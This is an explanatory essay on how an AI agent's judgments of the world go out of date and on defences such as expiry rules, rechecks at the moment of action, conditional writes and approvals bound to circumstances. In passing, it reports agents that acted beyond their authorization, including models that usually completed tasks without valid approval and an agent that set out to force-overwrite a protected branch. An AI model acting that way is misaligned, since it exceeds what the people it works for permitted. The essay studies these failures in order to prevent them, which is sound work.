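# When an AI agent should treat its judgment of a situation as out of date

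## How a correct judgment becomes outdated

An AI agent is a model that takes actions through tools over many steps. It acts on situational judgments, which are classifications of the present state of some part of the world, such as whether a lane is open or when an appointment starts. A correct judgment can become outdated if the world changes before the agent acts on it. Suppose a patient asks an agent to arrange a trip to a clinic. The agent correctly reads the appointment's location on Monday. On Tuesday the clinic moves the session to another building, and on Wednesday the agent books a taxi to the old address.

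*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tests nearly the same case. An agent has to choose and confirm a clinic appointment using mail, a calendar and a booking portal. The portal first shows one location for the session. Once the agent moves on to the booking form, the test software changes the stored location without immediately notifying the agent. The agent can still view the original page, so checking it again would reveal the move. The test judges the agent's choice against the portal's database at the moment of booking. That database is the authoritative record, the source that settles what is currently true for a task. The move is an unannounced change, one the agent receives no notice of. *STT-Arena* (2026), a test of tool-using agents in changing environments, lists acting on an outdated state of the world as a dominant failure.

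### Stale, wrong and expired

A judgment is stale when it was right at the time the agent made it and is no longer true. If the clinic had already moved the session when the agent first saw the old address, the error on Wednesday would not be staleness. Kadu and colleagues designed their software so that the change can happen only after the agent has first seen the old value. An agent with a stale judgment needs to look again, because no amount of care on Monday would have revealed a later change. A second look may not help an agent that misread the page, since it may only repeat the mistake, and that agent needs to read better. *StateWise* (2026), a study of the records that coding agents carry from task to task, gives an example in which an agent's notes describe a branch of a code repository as unprotected. The branch has since become protected, and the agent sets out to overwrite it by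 force. Such a note can be authentic and untampered with but no longer apply.

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) defines a stale observation precisely enough for a program to check. An agent's earlier observation of a resource is stale if it is still in the model's context and differs from what a new reading would return. In the paper's example, a shop's settings grant free shipping on orders of 100 or more. The agent reads the setting, someone lowers the threshold to 50, and the agent then answers that an order of 60 does not qualify. Both the observation and the judgment are out of date. A judgment can remain correct even when the observation behind it is stale. If the threshold had dropped only to 90, the order of 60 still would not have qualified.

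A judgment has expired when the agent may no longer act on it without a recheck, which is a new observation to find out whether the judgment still holds. Unlike staleness, which is a fact about the world, expiry is a rule about what the agent may do, so a judgment can be false but unexpired, or expired but still true. Since an agent cannot tell that a judgment has gone stale without new information from outside, it needs an expiry rule based on things it can observe, such as a date or a warning.

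An agent doesn't have to delete an outdated judgment. *PACMI* (2026), which tests how agents handle old memories, instructs its graders not to penalize an outdated memory when the question concerns the past. If the patient asks where the clinic was going to hold the session as of Monday, the old address is the right answer, though the agent would be wrong to present it as current.

### Where an agent keeps its judgments

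The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) divides the memory of language models into trained parameters, the context window and external storage. External storage includes saved notes, cached pages and databases, which go out of date in different ways, so it helps to consider them separately.

The context window is the text a model can read when it produces its next step. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which the model requests a tool, the surrounding software runs it and appends the result to the context, and the model continues from there. The clinic's address is therefore a line of text from Monday. Liu and colleagues stress that such results are snapshots and "not live views" of their sources. In an ordinary append-only history, a second reading adds a newer line further down and leaves the old one in place. *When Context Changes* (2026) found that models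 can still answer with an old value even when the current one is readable in the same context.

Users seldom tell an assistant when something in its saved memory (the notes and files that last from one session to the next) has become false. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and, months later, asks how to recover from a broken leg. The later message does not mention cycling, but the memory is out of date for now because the injury affects the commute. In other cases, the new message concerns the same thing as the old one but does not state the change, as when a user known to live in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment.

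Cached tool results are stored copies that spare the system a new fetch. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting in which ChatGPT searches stored web pages instead of the live web. The copies may be older than the live pages, and the results may not show when the system stored them. This blurs the line between stale and wrong, because a judgment that an agent forms today from an outdated copy is wrong from the start, even though the copy was right when the system stored it.

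An external database is one that someone else maintains for the agent and others to consult. Examples are the clinic's booking system and the HD maps, detailed stored maps of lanes, kerbs and signs, that some self-driving cars use. Staff and patients follow the booking system, which largely makes its contents true, but a road does not change to match its map. Software documentation can also fail to match what it describes, and Zhang and colleagues measured how such mismatches affect agents on programming tasks. With the library Torch, agents passed 75.6% of tasks with documentation for the right version, 71.1% with none and 37.8% with documentation for other versions. With Matplotlib, another library, the figures were 65.9%, 58.7% and 52.7%. The wrong versions were not necessarily older, so this is evidence about mismatched information in general, but it still counts against assuming that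 an old record is better than none.

Facts learned in training are stored in the model's parameters, which *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says "cannot be rapidly updated". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 as the end of the model's training data, 1 September 2026 as its release date and 1 September 2027 as its earliest retirement date. What the model learned in training was therefore at least two months old at release, and will be at least fourteen months old when Anthropic retires it.

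Each of these stores holds a copy or description of the world, which changes only when someone or something writes to it. When the clinic updates its own database, nothing carries the new entry into the agent's context, let alone into the model's parameters. Engineers can build a link that notifies the agent of such changes, but they have to build one for each kind of source, and it can only report what reaches that source.

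### When someone last looked

Two dates are easy to confuse in any stored record. The observation date is when someone last checked the world to support the judgment. The review date is when someone last confirmed the record, with or without checking the world again. Nautical charts show how far apart these dates can be. About half of the depth information on US charts came from surveys done before 1940, according to *How accurate are nautical charts?* (2016) from NOAA, the federal agency that makes the charts. One current chart may include an area that surveyors measured with a weighted line in 1910 and another they measured with sonar in 2010, as NOAA's *What does the age of the survey mean for nautical charts?* explains.

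The most prominent dates in a chart's record can be recent even when its depth measurements are old. For its digital chart images, NOAA listed a print date and the date through which staff had corrected or cleared the chart against notices to mariners, the bulletins that report new hazards and other changes. A notice may well contain a fresh observation of a buoy or wreck, but clearing a chart does not involve measuring the depths again. A captain who took the clearance date for the date of the depth measurements could be off by a century. To prevent this mistake, NOAA also prints a diagram that gives the survey years for each part of the chart.

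An agent can also make old information look recent without any human reviewer. If it summarizes its notes at the end of every session, an address recorded on Monday is copied into a file dated Friday, and next week the address looks several days newer than it is. Repeated review makes this worse because each confirmation makes the record seem more authoritative. In February 2026, a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed over 150 civilians. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote to the US defense secretary that the school had "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target", and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays reporting that the imagery in use was seven years old.

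### A constant rate of change

The simplest model of how quickly confidence in an old judgment should fall comes from work on search engines. In *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina (1999) studied how often a search engine should revisit the pages it has copied. They assumed that each page changes at random moments, independently of its earlier changes, at a steady average rate.

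Call that change rate r: how often, on average, the thing changes in a given period. In a very short interval d the chance of a change is about rd, and the chance of no change is 1 − rd. To last for a time t, the judgment has to survive t/d such intervals in a row, which has probability (1 − rd)^(t/d). As the intervals shrink, this approaches

e^(−rt).

With one change per 50 days, r is 0.02 per day, and the chance that a judgment still holds after 10 days is e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. It falls to about half after 35 days and to 0.37 after 50. Cho and Garcia-Molina compared the model with data from 270 web sites over more than four months and found that it described real page changes well.

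The elapsed time in this formula has to be measured from the observation date. If a building's use changes once in twenty years on average, and someone last looked at it ten years ago, the chance that the old description still holds is about 0.61. Using last month's review date instead would give a chance above 0.99.

A judgment may have been wrong for less time than has passed since the agent last looked. Cho and Garcia-Molina count a copy's age as zero while it is correct and measure it from when the source changes. In the 50-day example, this age on day 10 averages a little under one day across all copies, and about five days among those that are no longer correct.

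The formula rests on strong assumptions. It gives the chance that nothing has changed, but some things change and then change back. For a road that alternates between open and closed at the same average rate of one switch per 50 days, the chance that Monday's reading is correct after 10 days is (1 + e^(−2rt))/2, about 0.84, and it never drops below one half. An average rate can also differ greatly from the rate for an individual case. Cho and Garcia-Molina mention that pages on the CNN site changed about once a day, while the updates of any particular page depended on how its story developed. Changes also bunch together in time. *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance of an Incremental Web Crawler* cites a large study in which most web pages changed during US working hours. A copy from Friday evening would therefore be more reliable on Sunday than the formula implies, and a copy from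 Tuesday morning would be less reliable by that afternoon.

Changes bunch only mildly over office hours, but in wars, emergencies and outages the change rate can jump by a large factor within hours. The total number of changes expected since the observation date, counting both calm and turbulent periods, then replaces rt. Suppose the usual rate of 0.02 changes per day holds for nine of the ten days, and an emergency on the tenth raises it to one per day. That day adds as much to the total as fifty ordinary days. The total is 1.18, so the chance that the judgment still holds is about 0.31, compared with 0.82 under the constant-rate model.

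Evacuations and air strikes involve many consequential decisions in a short time, while roads close and people move into buildings meant for other uses. A change rate estimated from peaceful years can therefore be accurate on average but badly wrong for most of the decisions that matter. Errors will also tend to occur together, since one flood or offensive can make hundreds of stored judgments wrong at once.

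### Harm in both directions

A correct judgment that something is safe can become outdated when a new danger appears. For example, a nautical chart may mark a stretch of water as clear where a ship has since sunk. NOAA reports that new surveys routinely find uncharted features, some of them dangerous, and gives three explanations. Earlier surveys failed to detect some of these features, so the chart was wrong from the start. Others are wrecks and obstructions that have appeared since, or the results of natural change, so the chart was right when it was made but is now out of date.

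A site can just as easily stay labeled a threat after the threat is gone. Soldiers leave a barracks, a school moves in, and the record still lists a military site. The danger then comes from whoever acts on the record. Outdated information can also cause errors in either direction when the stakes are lower, as in a second test by Kadu and colleagues, where an agent approves insurance claims. The right amount is the claim minus the deductible, up to the policy's current limit. If 450 remains after the deductible and the limit has dropped unannounced from 500 to 300, an agent using the old limit pays 150 too much. If the limit has risen from 300 to 500, it pays 150 too little.

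No single assumption is cautious in every setting. A ship's navigator who assumes danger when unsure loses some time on a detour, but a system that selects targets could kill people by following the same rule. When a judgment expires, the agent must therefore stop relying on the old label and look again, rather than switch to the opposite label.

There are four main views of when an AI agent should treat a judgment as out of date. The first is that a judgment expires a set time after its observation date, whatever has happened since. The second is that the agent should check immediately before it does anything that depends on the judgment, however recently it last looked. The third is that the judgment stands until something indicates that the world has changed. The fourth is that the more serious and harder to reverse the harm from a mistaken act, the sooner the judgment behind it should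 expire.

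## The view that judgments should expire after a set time

On the first view, every judgment gets a lifetime when the agent makes it and expires when that lifetime runs out. Suppose an agent reads a clinic's address in a portal on Monday, and the clinic then moves to a new building. If the lifetime for an address is one day, the agent has to check the portal again before booking a taxi on Wednesday, and it will find the new address.

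The best argument for an expiry rule is that it still works when changes are unannounced, because the agent can always work out how long ago it last looked. This calculation requires no insight into how clinics operate, so a weak model can follow the rule as well as a strong one, and ordinary software can enforce it without calling the model. An auditor can later check compliance by comparing the timestamps of the observation and the action. Checking whether an agent had good reason to assume that nothing had changed is much harder.

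The rule also gives a guarantee that holds whatever the change rate. If a judgment was right at its observation date and has a lifetime L, it cannot have been stale for longer than L when the agent acts on it. Limiting the chance that it is stale at all does require an estimate of the change rate r. Under the constant-rate model, the chance of a change stays at or below p as long as

L ≤ −ln(1 − p)/r.

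If something changes once every 50 days on average, and the agent accepts a 5% chance that it has changed before the judgment expires, the judgment lasts about 2.6 days. But about 95% of rechecks on that schedule will find nothing new.

### Lifetimes and leases in computing

Web caches, the stores of copied pages that browsers and networks keep, have long worked this way. In *HTTP Caching*, the internet standard for these stores, Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke define a copy's freshness lifetime as the time from when the origin server, which holds the original, creates the copy until the copy expires. If the clinic's portal sends a page with a "max-age" of 86,400 seconds, a cache may reuse the copy for a day without contacting the portal. After that, it normally has to check with the portal that the copy is still valid. The portal sends back either the new page or a short "not modified"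 code that renews the copy's lifetime. Under the standard, a copy past its lifetime is "stale" even if the page has not changed.

When the origin server sets no lifetime, the cache may estimate one, typically 10% of the time since the page last changed. A page that has not changed for 50 days is treated as fresh for five days, and one that changed five hours ago for half an hour. This is a crude estimate of how often the page changes, but the cache can make it without analyzing the page's content.

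Any expiry rule must also cover what happens when a recheck fails. By default, a cache that has lost its connection may serve an expired copy. A server can forbid this with the "must-revalidate" instruction, which requires the cache to return an error instead. Fielding and colleagues reserve the instruction for cases where skipping the check could cause incorrect operation, such as a financial transaction that silently fails. They also require a cache without a clock to recheck before every use.

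A freshness lifetime is only the server's forecast that a page is unlikely to change in any way that matters, and the clinic can still move the session an hour later. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed a stronger arrangement for computers that share files. The server issues each copy with a lease, which guarantees that for a fixed term nobody will change the file without the leaseholder's approval. In their example, a workstation gets a ten-second lease on a program file. If it needs the file again five seconds later, it can use its own copy without checking with the server, because the copy is certain to be current. When someone installs a new version, the server first requests approval from each leaseholder. If a leaseholder has crashed and cannot answer, the server waits for that lease to run out.

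That delay is one reason to keep terms short. Using data from a working file system, Gray and Cheriton calculated that a ten-second lease on unshared files would cut checking traffic to a tenth of what checking before every read would need. Much longer terms would save little more. The server can set a different term for each file, down to zero for files that many computers keep changing. The guarantee depends on the clocks. If the server's clock runs fast or the leaseholder's runs slow, the server may allow a change while the leaseholder still relies on the old copy.

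During a lease, a correct judgment cannot go stale, but a source can grant a lease only over changes it controls. A booking portal could hold an appointment for ten minutes while an agent arranges the taxi, but nobody can promise that a road will stay open through a flood. Some sources could make such promises but do not. Gray and Cheriton contrast leases with the internet's domain name system, where a server sets how long others may keep an address but can still change it during that time.

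### The 28-day cycle of aeronautical charts

Aviation gives airspace information something close to a fixed term. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Annex 15* (2018) requires significant changes to runways, air routes, radio frequencies and permanent restricted areas to take effect on common dates 28 days apart, and the details must reach users at least 28 days in advance. Unless it concerns something temporary, the information must then stay unchanged for at least another 28 days. A pilot with the current edition therefore knows when it will expire and that most planned changes will wait until then. The common dates also keep pilots, controllers and flight computers working from the same information, which the organization calls essential for efficiency and safety.

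The length of the cycle varies by product. In the United States, the FAA announced on its *Aeronautical Chart Bulletins* page that all visual charts would follow a 56-day cycle and that the separate bulletins would end in February 2021.

Authorities can schedule a new air route, but not snow on a runway or volcanic ash. ICAO requires prompt notices, known as NOTAMs, for such hazards and for significant changes made at short notice. A pilot who checked only that the chart was in date would miss these hazards and changes. Since even this carefully run schedule for updating charts has to be supplemented by notices, it supports expiry by age as one safeguard among others, but gives little support to using it alone.

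### How often a record is right on average

The formula e^(−rt) applies to one particular time after an observation. An agent may act at any point between two rechecks, so what it needs is the average over the whole interval. If the agent rechecks at a fixed interval I, that average is

(1/I) ∫₀ᴵ e^(−rt) dt = (1 − e^(−rI))/(rI).

Cho and Garcia-Molina call this the time-averaged freshness of a copy, the long-run share of time that it is correct. Rechecking as often as the thing changes keeps the copy correct only 63% of the time, since some changes fall early in an interval and stay undetected for most of it. Keeping it correct 80% of the time takes about two rechecks per change. For the item that changes once per 50 days, that means a recheck every 23 days, while 90% takes one about every 11 days and 99% takes one a day. When rI is small, the share of time spent out of date is roughly rI/2,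 so halving it takes twice as many rechecks.

Regular timing helps as well. If there is one recheck per change on average, the copy is correct 63% of the time when rechecks are evenly spaced and half the time when they come at random, because the accuracy lost in the long gaps outweighs the accuracy gained in the short ones. This is a reason to prefer a timetable to checking whenever someone thinks of it.

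### Where to spend scarce rechecks

An agent that tracks many things may not be able to recheck them all as often as needed. Suppose it tracks two items, one that changes nine times a day and one that changes once a day, and it can make only one recheck a day. Cho and Garcia-Molina showed that the recheck should go to the item that changes less often if the aim is to keep as much of the record correct as possible.

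With r = 9 and I = 1, the formula gives (1 − e^(−9))/9, or about 0.11 days, so rechecking the fast item gives the agent about two hours and forty minutes of correct information before the next change. With r = 1, the formula gives 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63 days, so rechecking the slow item gives about fifteen hours. The item the agent neglects contributes nothing in the long run, because its old value eventually stops being reliable.

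If the agent can't split its second daily recheck between the two items, that recheck should also go to the slow item. It raises the slow item's figure from 0.63 to 0.79, a gain of 0.16, while a first daily recheck of the fast item would add only 0.11. The third does more good on the fast item, because another recheck of the slow one would add just 0.06.

The same pattern appears with more items. Cho and Garcia-Molina considered five items that change one, two, three, four and five times a day, with five rechecks a day to share among them. The best rates were 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14 and zero rechecks a day, so the item that changes most often gets none. They also proved that rechecking every item equally often is never worse, on average, than rechecking each in proportion to how often it changes.

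This result depends on counting every item equally. In the two-item case, the agent should recheck the fast item instead once a correct value for it is worth more than about 5.7 times (0.63/0.11) as much as a correct value for the slow item. That ratio is easy to reach. For example, an agent that dispatches ambulances should recheck whether an ambulance bay is free (the fast item) rather than a clinic's opening hours (the slow item).

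The best rates also depend on the aim. Cho and Garcia-Molina found that, if the goal is to minimize how long the record has been out of date, the best rates for the five items run from 0.84 for the slowest-changing to 1.09 for the fastest. Abandoning an item does very badly by that measure because its time out of date grows without limit.

A search engine that stops rechecking a fast-changing page can keep showing the old copy, because a user who clicks through will see the current page. But an agent that stops tracking a fast-changing item should treat its stored value as expired, and it has to check the item again whenever a task depends on it.

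### Timestamps and decay in agent memory

Many recent memory systems for agents record when they stored each item, but they often use the date to rank memories, which is weaker than making them expire. *Memory Management and Contextual Consistency for Long-Running Low-Code Agents* (2025) describes a typical scheme. Each entry gets a recency score that falls exponentially with age, and the system adds this to a score for relevance to the current task and a score for importance, which a person assigns. Entries with low totals become candidates for removal. A very old entry can therefore survive on relevance and importance alone. For example, a clinic's old address could stay in memory because it is highly relevant to booking a taxi there.

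*Caching for the Future* (Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system modelled on the western scrub jay, a bird that recovers the worms it has hidden while they are fresh and switches to its peanuts once the worms have rotted. A language model assigns each memory a perishability p between 0 and 1 and a time horizon h, and the memory's usefulness falls with time t as e^(−pt/h). Stable knowledge gets a perishability of about 0.05 and passing details about 0.9. If the model fails to classify a memory, the software uses keywords instead, such as treating a memory that contains the word "today" as short-lived.

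On a test with held-out lengths of time, removing the decay cut the system's main score by a factor of 5.7 but did not change its accuracy at detecting outdated memories. The system's advantage also shrank with stronger language models and reversed on tasks that required consolidating facts. Bhandari and colleagues have good evidence that decay by type helps to choose among memories, but much less evidence that it helps an agent recognize which ones are out of date.

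*Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) sorts personal facts into eleven classes, each with its own half-life, the time it takes a memory's score to fall by half. The half-life is 19 days for facts about a person's identity, including where they work, and 4 days for logistical details. Mullick and Tüzün set these figures by hand so that memories would rank in a sensible order. The figures make no sense as rates of change, since half of all workers do not change employers every 19 days. For ten of the eleven classes, multiplying or dividing the decay rate by four barely changed the results. In an actual expiry rule, the same adjustment could turn a weekly recheck into a monthly one.

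Mullick and Tüzün also use expiry in the strict sense, for facts that have their own end date. A flight at six tomorrow morning gains priority as it approaches and expires once the time has passed. When Chao and colleagues built their memory test, they similarly asked a model to estimate the last date on which a user's new circumstances would plausibly still apply. If the user mentioned a condition lasting six weeks, the model calculated the date, and if the user had moved to a new city, it chose one far in the future. An expiry field is plainly better than a decay curve for facts that include an end date, though an appointment can still be rescheduled.

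### One lifetime for many kinds of fact

The most common objection to expiry by age is that no single lifetime suits everything an agent knows. Bhandari and colleagues point out that a user's profession may hold for years, while the room for a morning meeting is out of date by the afternoon. An agent that applied the same lifetime to both would either ask about the profession every day or send the user to the wrong room.

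The obvious reply is to set lifetimes by class of fact, as both of these 2026 systems do with their decay rates. The evidence that this improves answers is mixed. When Mullick and Tüzün replaced their eleven classes with generic rules for tracking what was current, the share of correct answers did not change significantly, but the share of queries that got made-up answers rose from 12.0% to 24.2%.

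Classes also solve only part of the original problem, because facts in the same class can change at very different rates. Suppose that half the facts in a class change once in 10 days and half once in 1,000. A lifetime of one day keeps the average chance of a change near 5%, but the chance is nearly 10% for the fast half and 0.1% for the slow half. Finer classes reduce this spread, but somebody has to define them and estimate a rate for each, so the rule loses some of the simplicity that made it attractive. A designer can also shorten a lifetime because a mistake would have serious consequences, even if the facts change slowly.

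### Renewed dates on old observations

A more serious objection is that the clock can restart without anyone checking whether the judgment still holds. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a framework in which a memory's relevance decays with the time since the agent last successfully retrieved it. The system removes or archives the memory once its relevance falls below a threshold. An address that the agent retrieves every day would never fall below that threshold, however long ago anyone checked it. This may be a sensible way to decide what to keep in storage, but as an expiry rule it would keep the judgments an agent uses most from expiring, and errors in those would do the most damage. The repeated revalidation of the school in Minab suggests that people can restart the clock in this way too.

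Web caching has a good answer to part of this problem. Under the rules that Fielding and colleagues set out, reading a copy or passing it along does not reset its age. When one cache supplies another, it sends the copy's age too, and the second cache adds its own storage time. Only the origin server can reset the age, by confirming the copy or issuing a new one. An agent's memory could follow the same rule, so that an address copied from Monday's notes into Friday's summary would keep Monday's observation date.

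An agent can recheck its copy of a web page with the origin server, because the server determines what the page currently contains. Checking a copy of a building record against a database is weaker, because a building can change without the database being updated. If the agent resets the expiry clock after this check, it does so knowing only that the two records agree, and both may be based on the same old photograph.

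## The view that judgments should be checked at the moment of action

On the second view, a judgment only has to be true when the agent uses it, so the agent should check again immediately before any consequential step. In the clinic example, it would reopen the booking portal just before ordering the taxi, even if it had read the address two minutes earlier, because an address that was right on Monday doesn't help the patient if the clinic has since moved.

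After such a recheck, the judgment can be stale only if something changes before the agent acts. Under the constant-rate model, the chance of a change during a short gap g is roughly rg. For something that changes once every 50 days on average, a two-second gap leaves a chance of less than one in two million. For something that changes once an hour, the same gap leaves a chance of about one in 1,800. With a fixed lifetime instead of a recheck, the hourly case would need a lifetime of about three minutes to keep the chance below 5%. The agent also doesn't need a good estimate of r, because a small risk usually stays small even if the estimate is several times too low.

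Checking at the moment of action also saves the agent from refreshing judgments it never uses. An agent that checks the 50-day item on a fixed schedule has to do so eleven or twelve times a month to keep the chance of a change between checks below 5%. If it acts on the item once a month, it needs only one check, just before it acts.

### Verification before an attack

The law of war contains a similar rule. Article 57 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty on the protection of civilians, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. It also requires them to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection.

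Article 52 defines a military objective partly by the advantage that destroying it would bring "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A school is therefore not a lawful target just because it used to be a barracks. If an attacker is unsure whether a place normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a school or a house, is contributing to military action, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that it is not. But an attacker relying on an outdated record of a barracks may feel no doubt, so the duty to verify is the more important safeguard against stale judgments.

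Article 57 places that duty on the people who plan or decide on an attack, who may do so long before anyone carries it out. Quéguiner (2006), an ICRC legal adviser writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that if time has passed since the planning, the attacker must update the information and confirm that the target's nature has not changed. Quéguiner also stresses that the duty to cancel or suspend applies to the crews who carry out attacks, since they may see things the planners could not.

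One of Quéguiner's examples comes from NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. On 14 April 1999, after a series of attacks on a convoy, NATO planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. After reports of both military and civilian vehicles, NATO cancelled all further attacks. Quéguiner considers the suspension correct but says the doubts should have arisen before the first attacks.

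What the rule requires depends on what counts as "feasible". Quéguiner takes it to require systematic use of the most effective means reasonably available, but not that every army own advanced surveillance equipment. A person who takes these precautions in good faith can make a mistake without breaking the rule. Several states declared their own interpretations when they joined the treaty (WIPO's legal database reproduces them). Austria treats the information actually available to a commander at the time of the decision as decisive. Belgium refers to information that was available and that the commander could feasibly obtain, which leaves more room to ask whether someone should have looked again. According to the ICRC's casebook, which precautions are feasible remains controversial in many cases, and a target's urgency and importance may affect the answer.

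The treaty has 175 parties, but several major military powers have not joined. As of June 2025, the United States, Iran and Pakistan had signed but not ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey had not signed. It therefore binds neither the United States nor Iran, where the Minab strike took place. Customary law may still require states outside the treaty to verify, and Quéguiner argues that Article 57 codified a duty that already existed.

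### The gap between check and use

Programmers call the same problem "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. A program checks that something is true, then acts on it after it has stopped being true. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem for agents that use web browsers as a change to the page, after the agent has looked at it, that alters what the agent's chosen action refers to. A new advert at the foot of a shopping page doesn't affect a purchase, but a new price beside the same "buy" button does, because the agent may have chosen to click only because the old price was within the user's limit.

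Language models make the gap between observing a page and acting on it unusually long. After capturing a page, the agent runs the model to interpret it and choose an action. This can take several seconds, during which the page continues to load and update. Jiang and colleagues point out that browsers have no standard way for an outside program to freeze a page while it decides.

Operating systems have dealt with the problem for decades, often by combining the check and the use in one operation that nothing can interrupt. For records in a database, a common form of this remedy is the version-conditional write. The database gives each record a version number that increases with every change, and a write succeeds only if the number is still the one the agent saw. A booking would go as follows:

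1. The agent reads an appointment record in the clinic's database. It shows a free slot at noon in the old building, and the record is at version 7.
2. The agent spends 30 seconds working out whether the patient can get there.
3. Meanwhile, the clinic moves the session to a new building, and the record goes to version 8.
4. The agent sends its booking with the condition that the record must still be at version 7.
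5. The database compares the numbers, finds that they differ and rejects the booking without changing anything.
6. The agent reads version 8 and sees the new address. If the patient can get there, it sends the booking again, this time on condition that the record is at version 8.

The database has to compare the version numbers and write the booking in a single operation. If the agent reads version number 7 and then sends an ordinary booking, the clinic can still move the session in between. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) warns that software that carries out an agent's approved actions can miss a change in this way.

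Unlike a lease, a conditional write lets others change the record, but the agent must start again if they do. This works well when changes are rare. Under the constant-rate model, an attempt that takes time g succeeds with probability e^(−rg), so with one change a minute and 30 seconds of planning, the agent needs about 1.6 attempts on average. With a change every ten seconds, it needs about 20, and it would do better to reserve the slot before planning.

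The condition also covers only what the database records. The clinic's database can reject a booking based on an old version, but a taxi firm's database has no access to the clinic's version numbers. The agent can still order a taxi to the wrong building if the clinic moves the session just after the agent confirms the appointment.

### Experiments with agents

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a test called TOCTOU-Bench to measure how often such gaps occur in agents' work. They adapted 66 tasks, each needing at least two tool calls, from an existing test of agents in banking, messaging, travel and office work. They checked the tasks by hand and found that 56 contained a possible gap, where an agent reads something and later acts on the assumption that it has not changed.

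They then tried three countermeasures with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of plans with a gap only from 55 to 53. A monitor for risky pairs of tool calls caught only 25% of the vulnerable cases in the test's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans, because it relied on descriptions of the tools and did not take the task into account. Combining two tool calls into one shortened the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in the messaging tasks.

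With all three in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The drop in vulnerable runs is weak evidence, because on 66 tasks it is a difference of about three runs. The main text also does not explain why only 12% of the executed runs counted as vulnerable when 55 of the 66 plans did. The shorter gap is better established, and under the constant-rate model it would cut the chance of a change within the gap by a factor of about 22.

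Fusing two tools saves time because the model no longer has to interpret the first tool's result before calling the second. This works for checks that ordinary software can make, such as whether a price is below a limit. If the agent has to judge whether a patient can reach a new building, the model needs time to think, so there is again a gap between the check and the action.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten popular open-source browser agents on artificial and real websites and found that agents across the group could act on a page that had changed since they last looked at it. Layouts shifted, content such as prices changed, or something such as a login session expired. Their defence records changes to the page while the agent is planning, then checks the record just before the agent acts. If a change could affect the action, the defence blocks the action and tells the user what changed.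 This reduces the time between the last check and the action from seconds to around a hundred milliseconds and adds negligible running time.

Software can also enforce a check that the model would otherwise skip. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that tests every proposed tool call against written rules before the call runs. One rule for a shop requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card, and the system looks up the order's recorded payment method instead of relying on the conversation. In tests with shop and airline policies, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The share of tasks completed within policy also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, which shows that compulsory checks need not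 make an agent less useful. The rules concern the order of steps and the conditions for each one, so the results don't show how well agents cope with changes over time.

### Approvals that lapse

A user's approval also depends on circumstances that can change. If a patient approves a taxi to the clinic and the clinic then moves across town, the agent has permission for a trip that no longer serves its purpose. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves an invoice for payment and then blocks the vendor. The paper proposes software that ties each approval to the circumstances in which someone gave it, so the old approval no longer authorizes the payment. *Loop Engineering* (2026) applies the same principle to coding agents. An approval covers one exact version of the code, and any new version needs a new approval, even if the proposed change keeps its name.

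An agent can miss a lapsed approval if it checks only the version of the affected record. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, describes software whose owner withdraws permission after an agent prepares to release it. The software has not changed, so a version check passes and the release goes ahead. An approval can also still be valid when the record has changed. In an experiment in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, one agent session read a file and requested approval to rewrite it. While the request was pending, another session saved newer content. When the approval came through, the software checked the permissions but not the file's version, so it overwrote the newer content.

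Checking that an approval is still live and that it matches the current facts can fail if the software checks the two conditions separately. In Santos-Grueiro's example, the owner of a support ticket approves a change when the ticket is at version 7, approves it again at version 8, and then withdraws only the second approval. A program that looks separately for a live approval and for one that matches version 8 finds both, although nobody currently approves a change to version 8. Santos-Grueiro proposes requiring a single approval that is live, matches the current facts and covers the exact action.

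Santos-Grueiro also collected seventeen security advisories for faults since fixed in three agent products. In twelve, an approval did not cover what the agent did, although nothing had changed since the approval was given. In the other five, an approval remained in force after the facts behind it changed, as when a script was rewritten. Most of these failures therefore did not involve an out-of-date approval, and rechecking the facts alone would not have prevented them.

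Human review gives the facts more time to change. In an example from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), one agent asks a person to approve an expense, and another agent spends part of the team's remaining budget while the person is deciding. If the first agent acted on the approval without rechecking the budget, the team would exceed its limit. The software should either reserve the money before the review starts or check the budget again when the review ends.

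Leaving these checks to the model is risky. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks whose instructions stated the rule on approvals, then changed the relevant facts. When the models received no notice of the change, all five usually completed the tasks without valid authority, even where they could have discovered the change by looking. In another set of tests, the change came after the model's last turn, so the model could not react. A software check at the point of action blocked 28 unauthorized writes in those tests. The check added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

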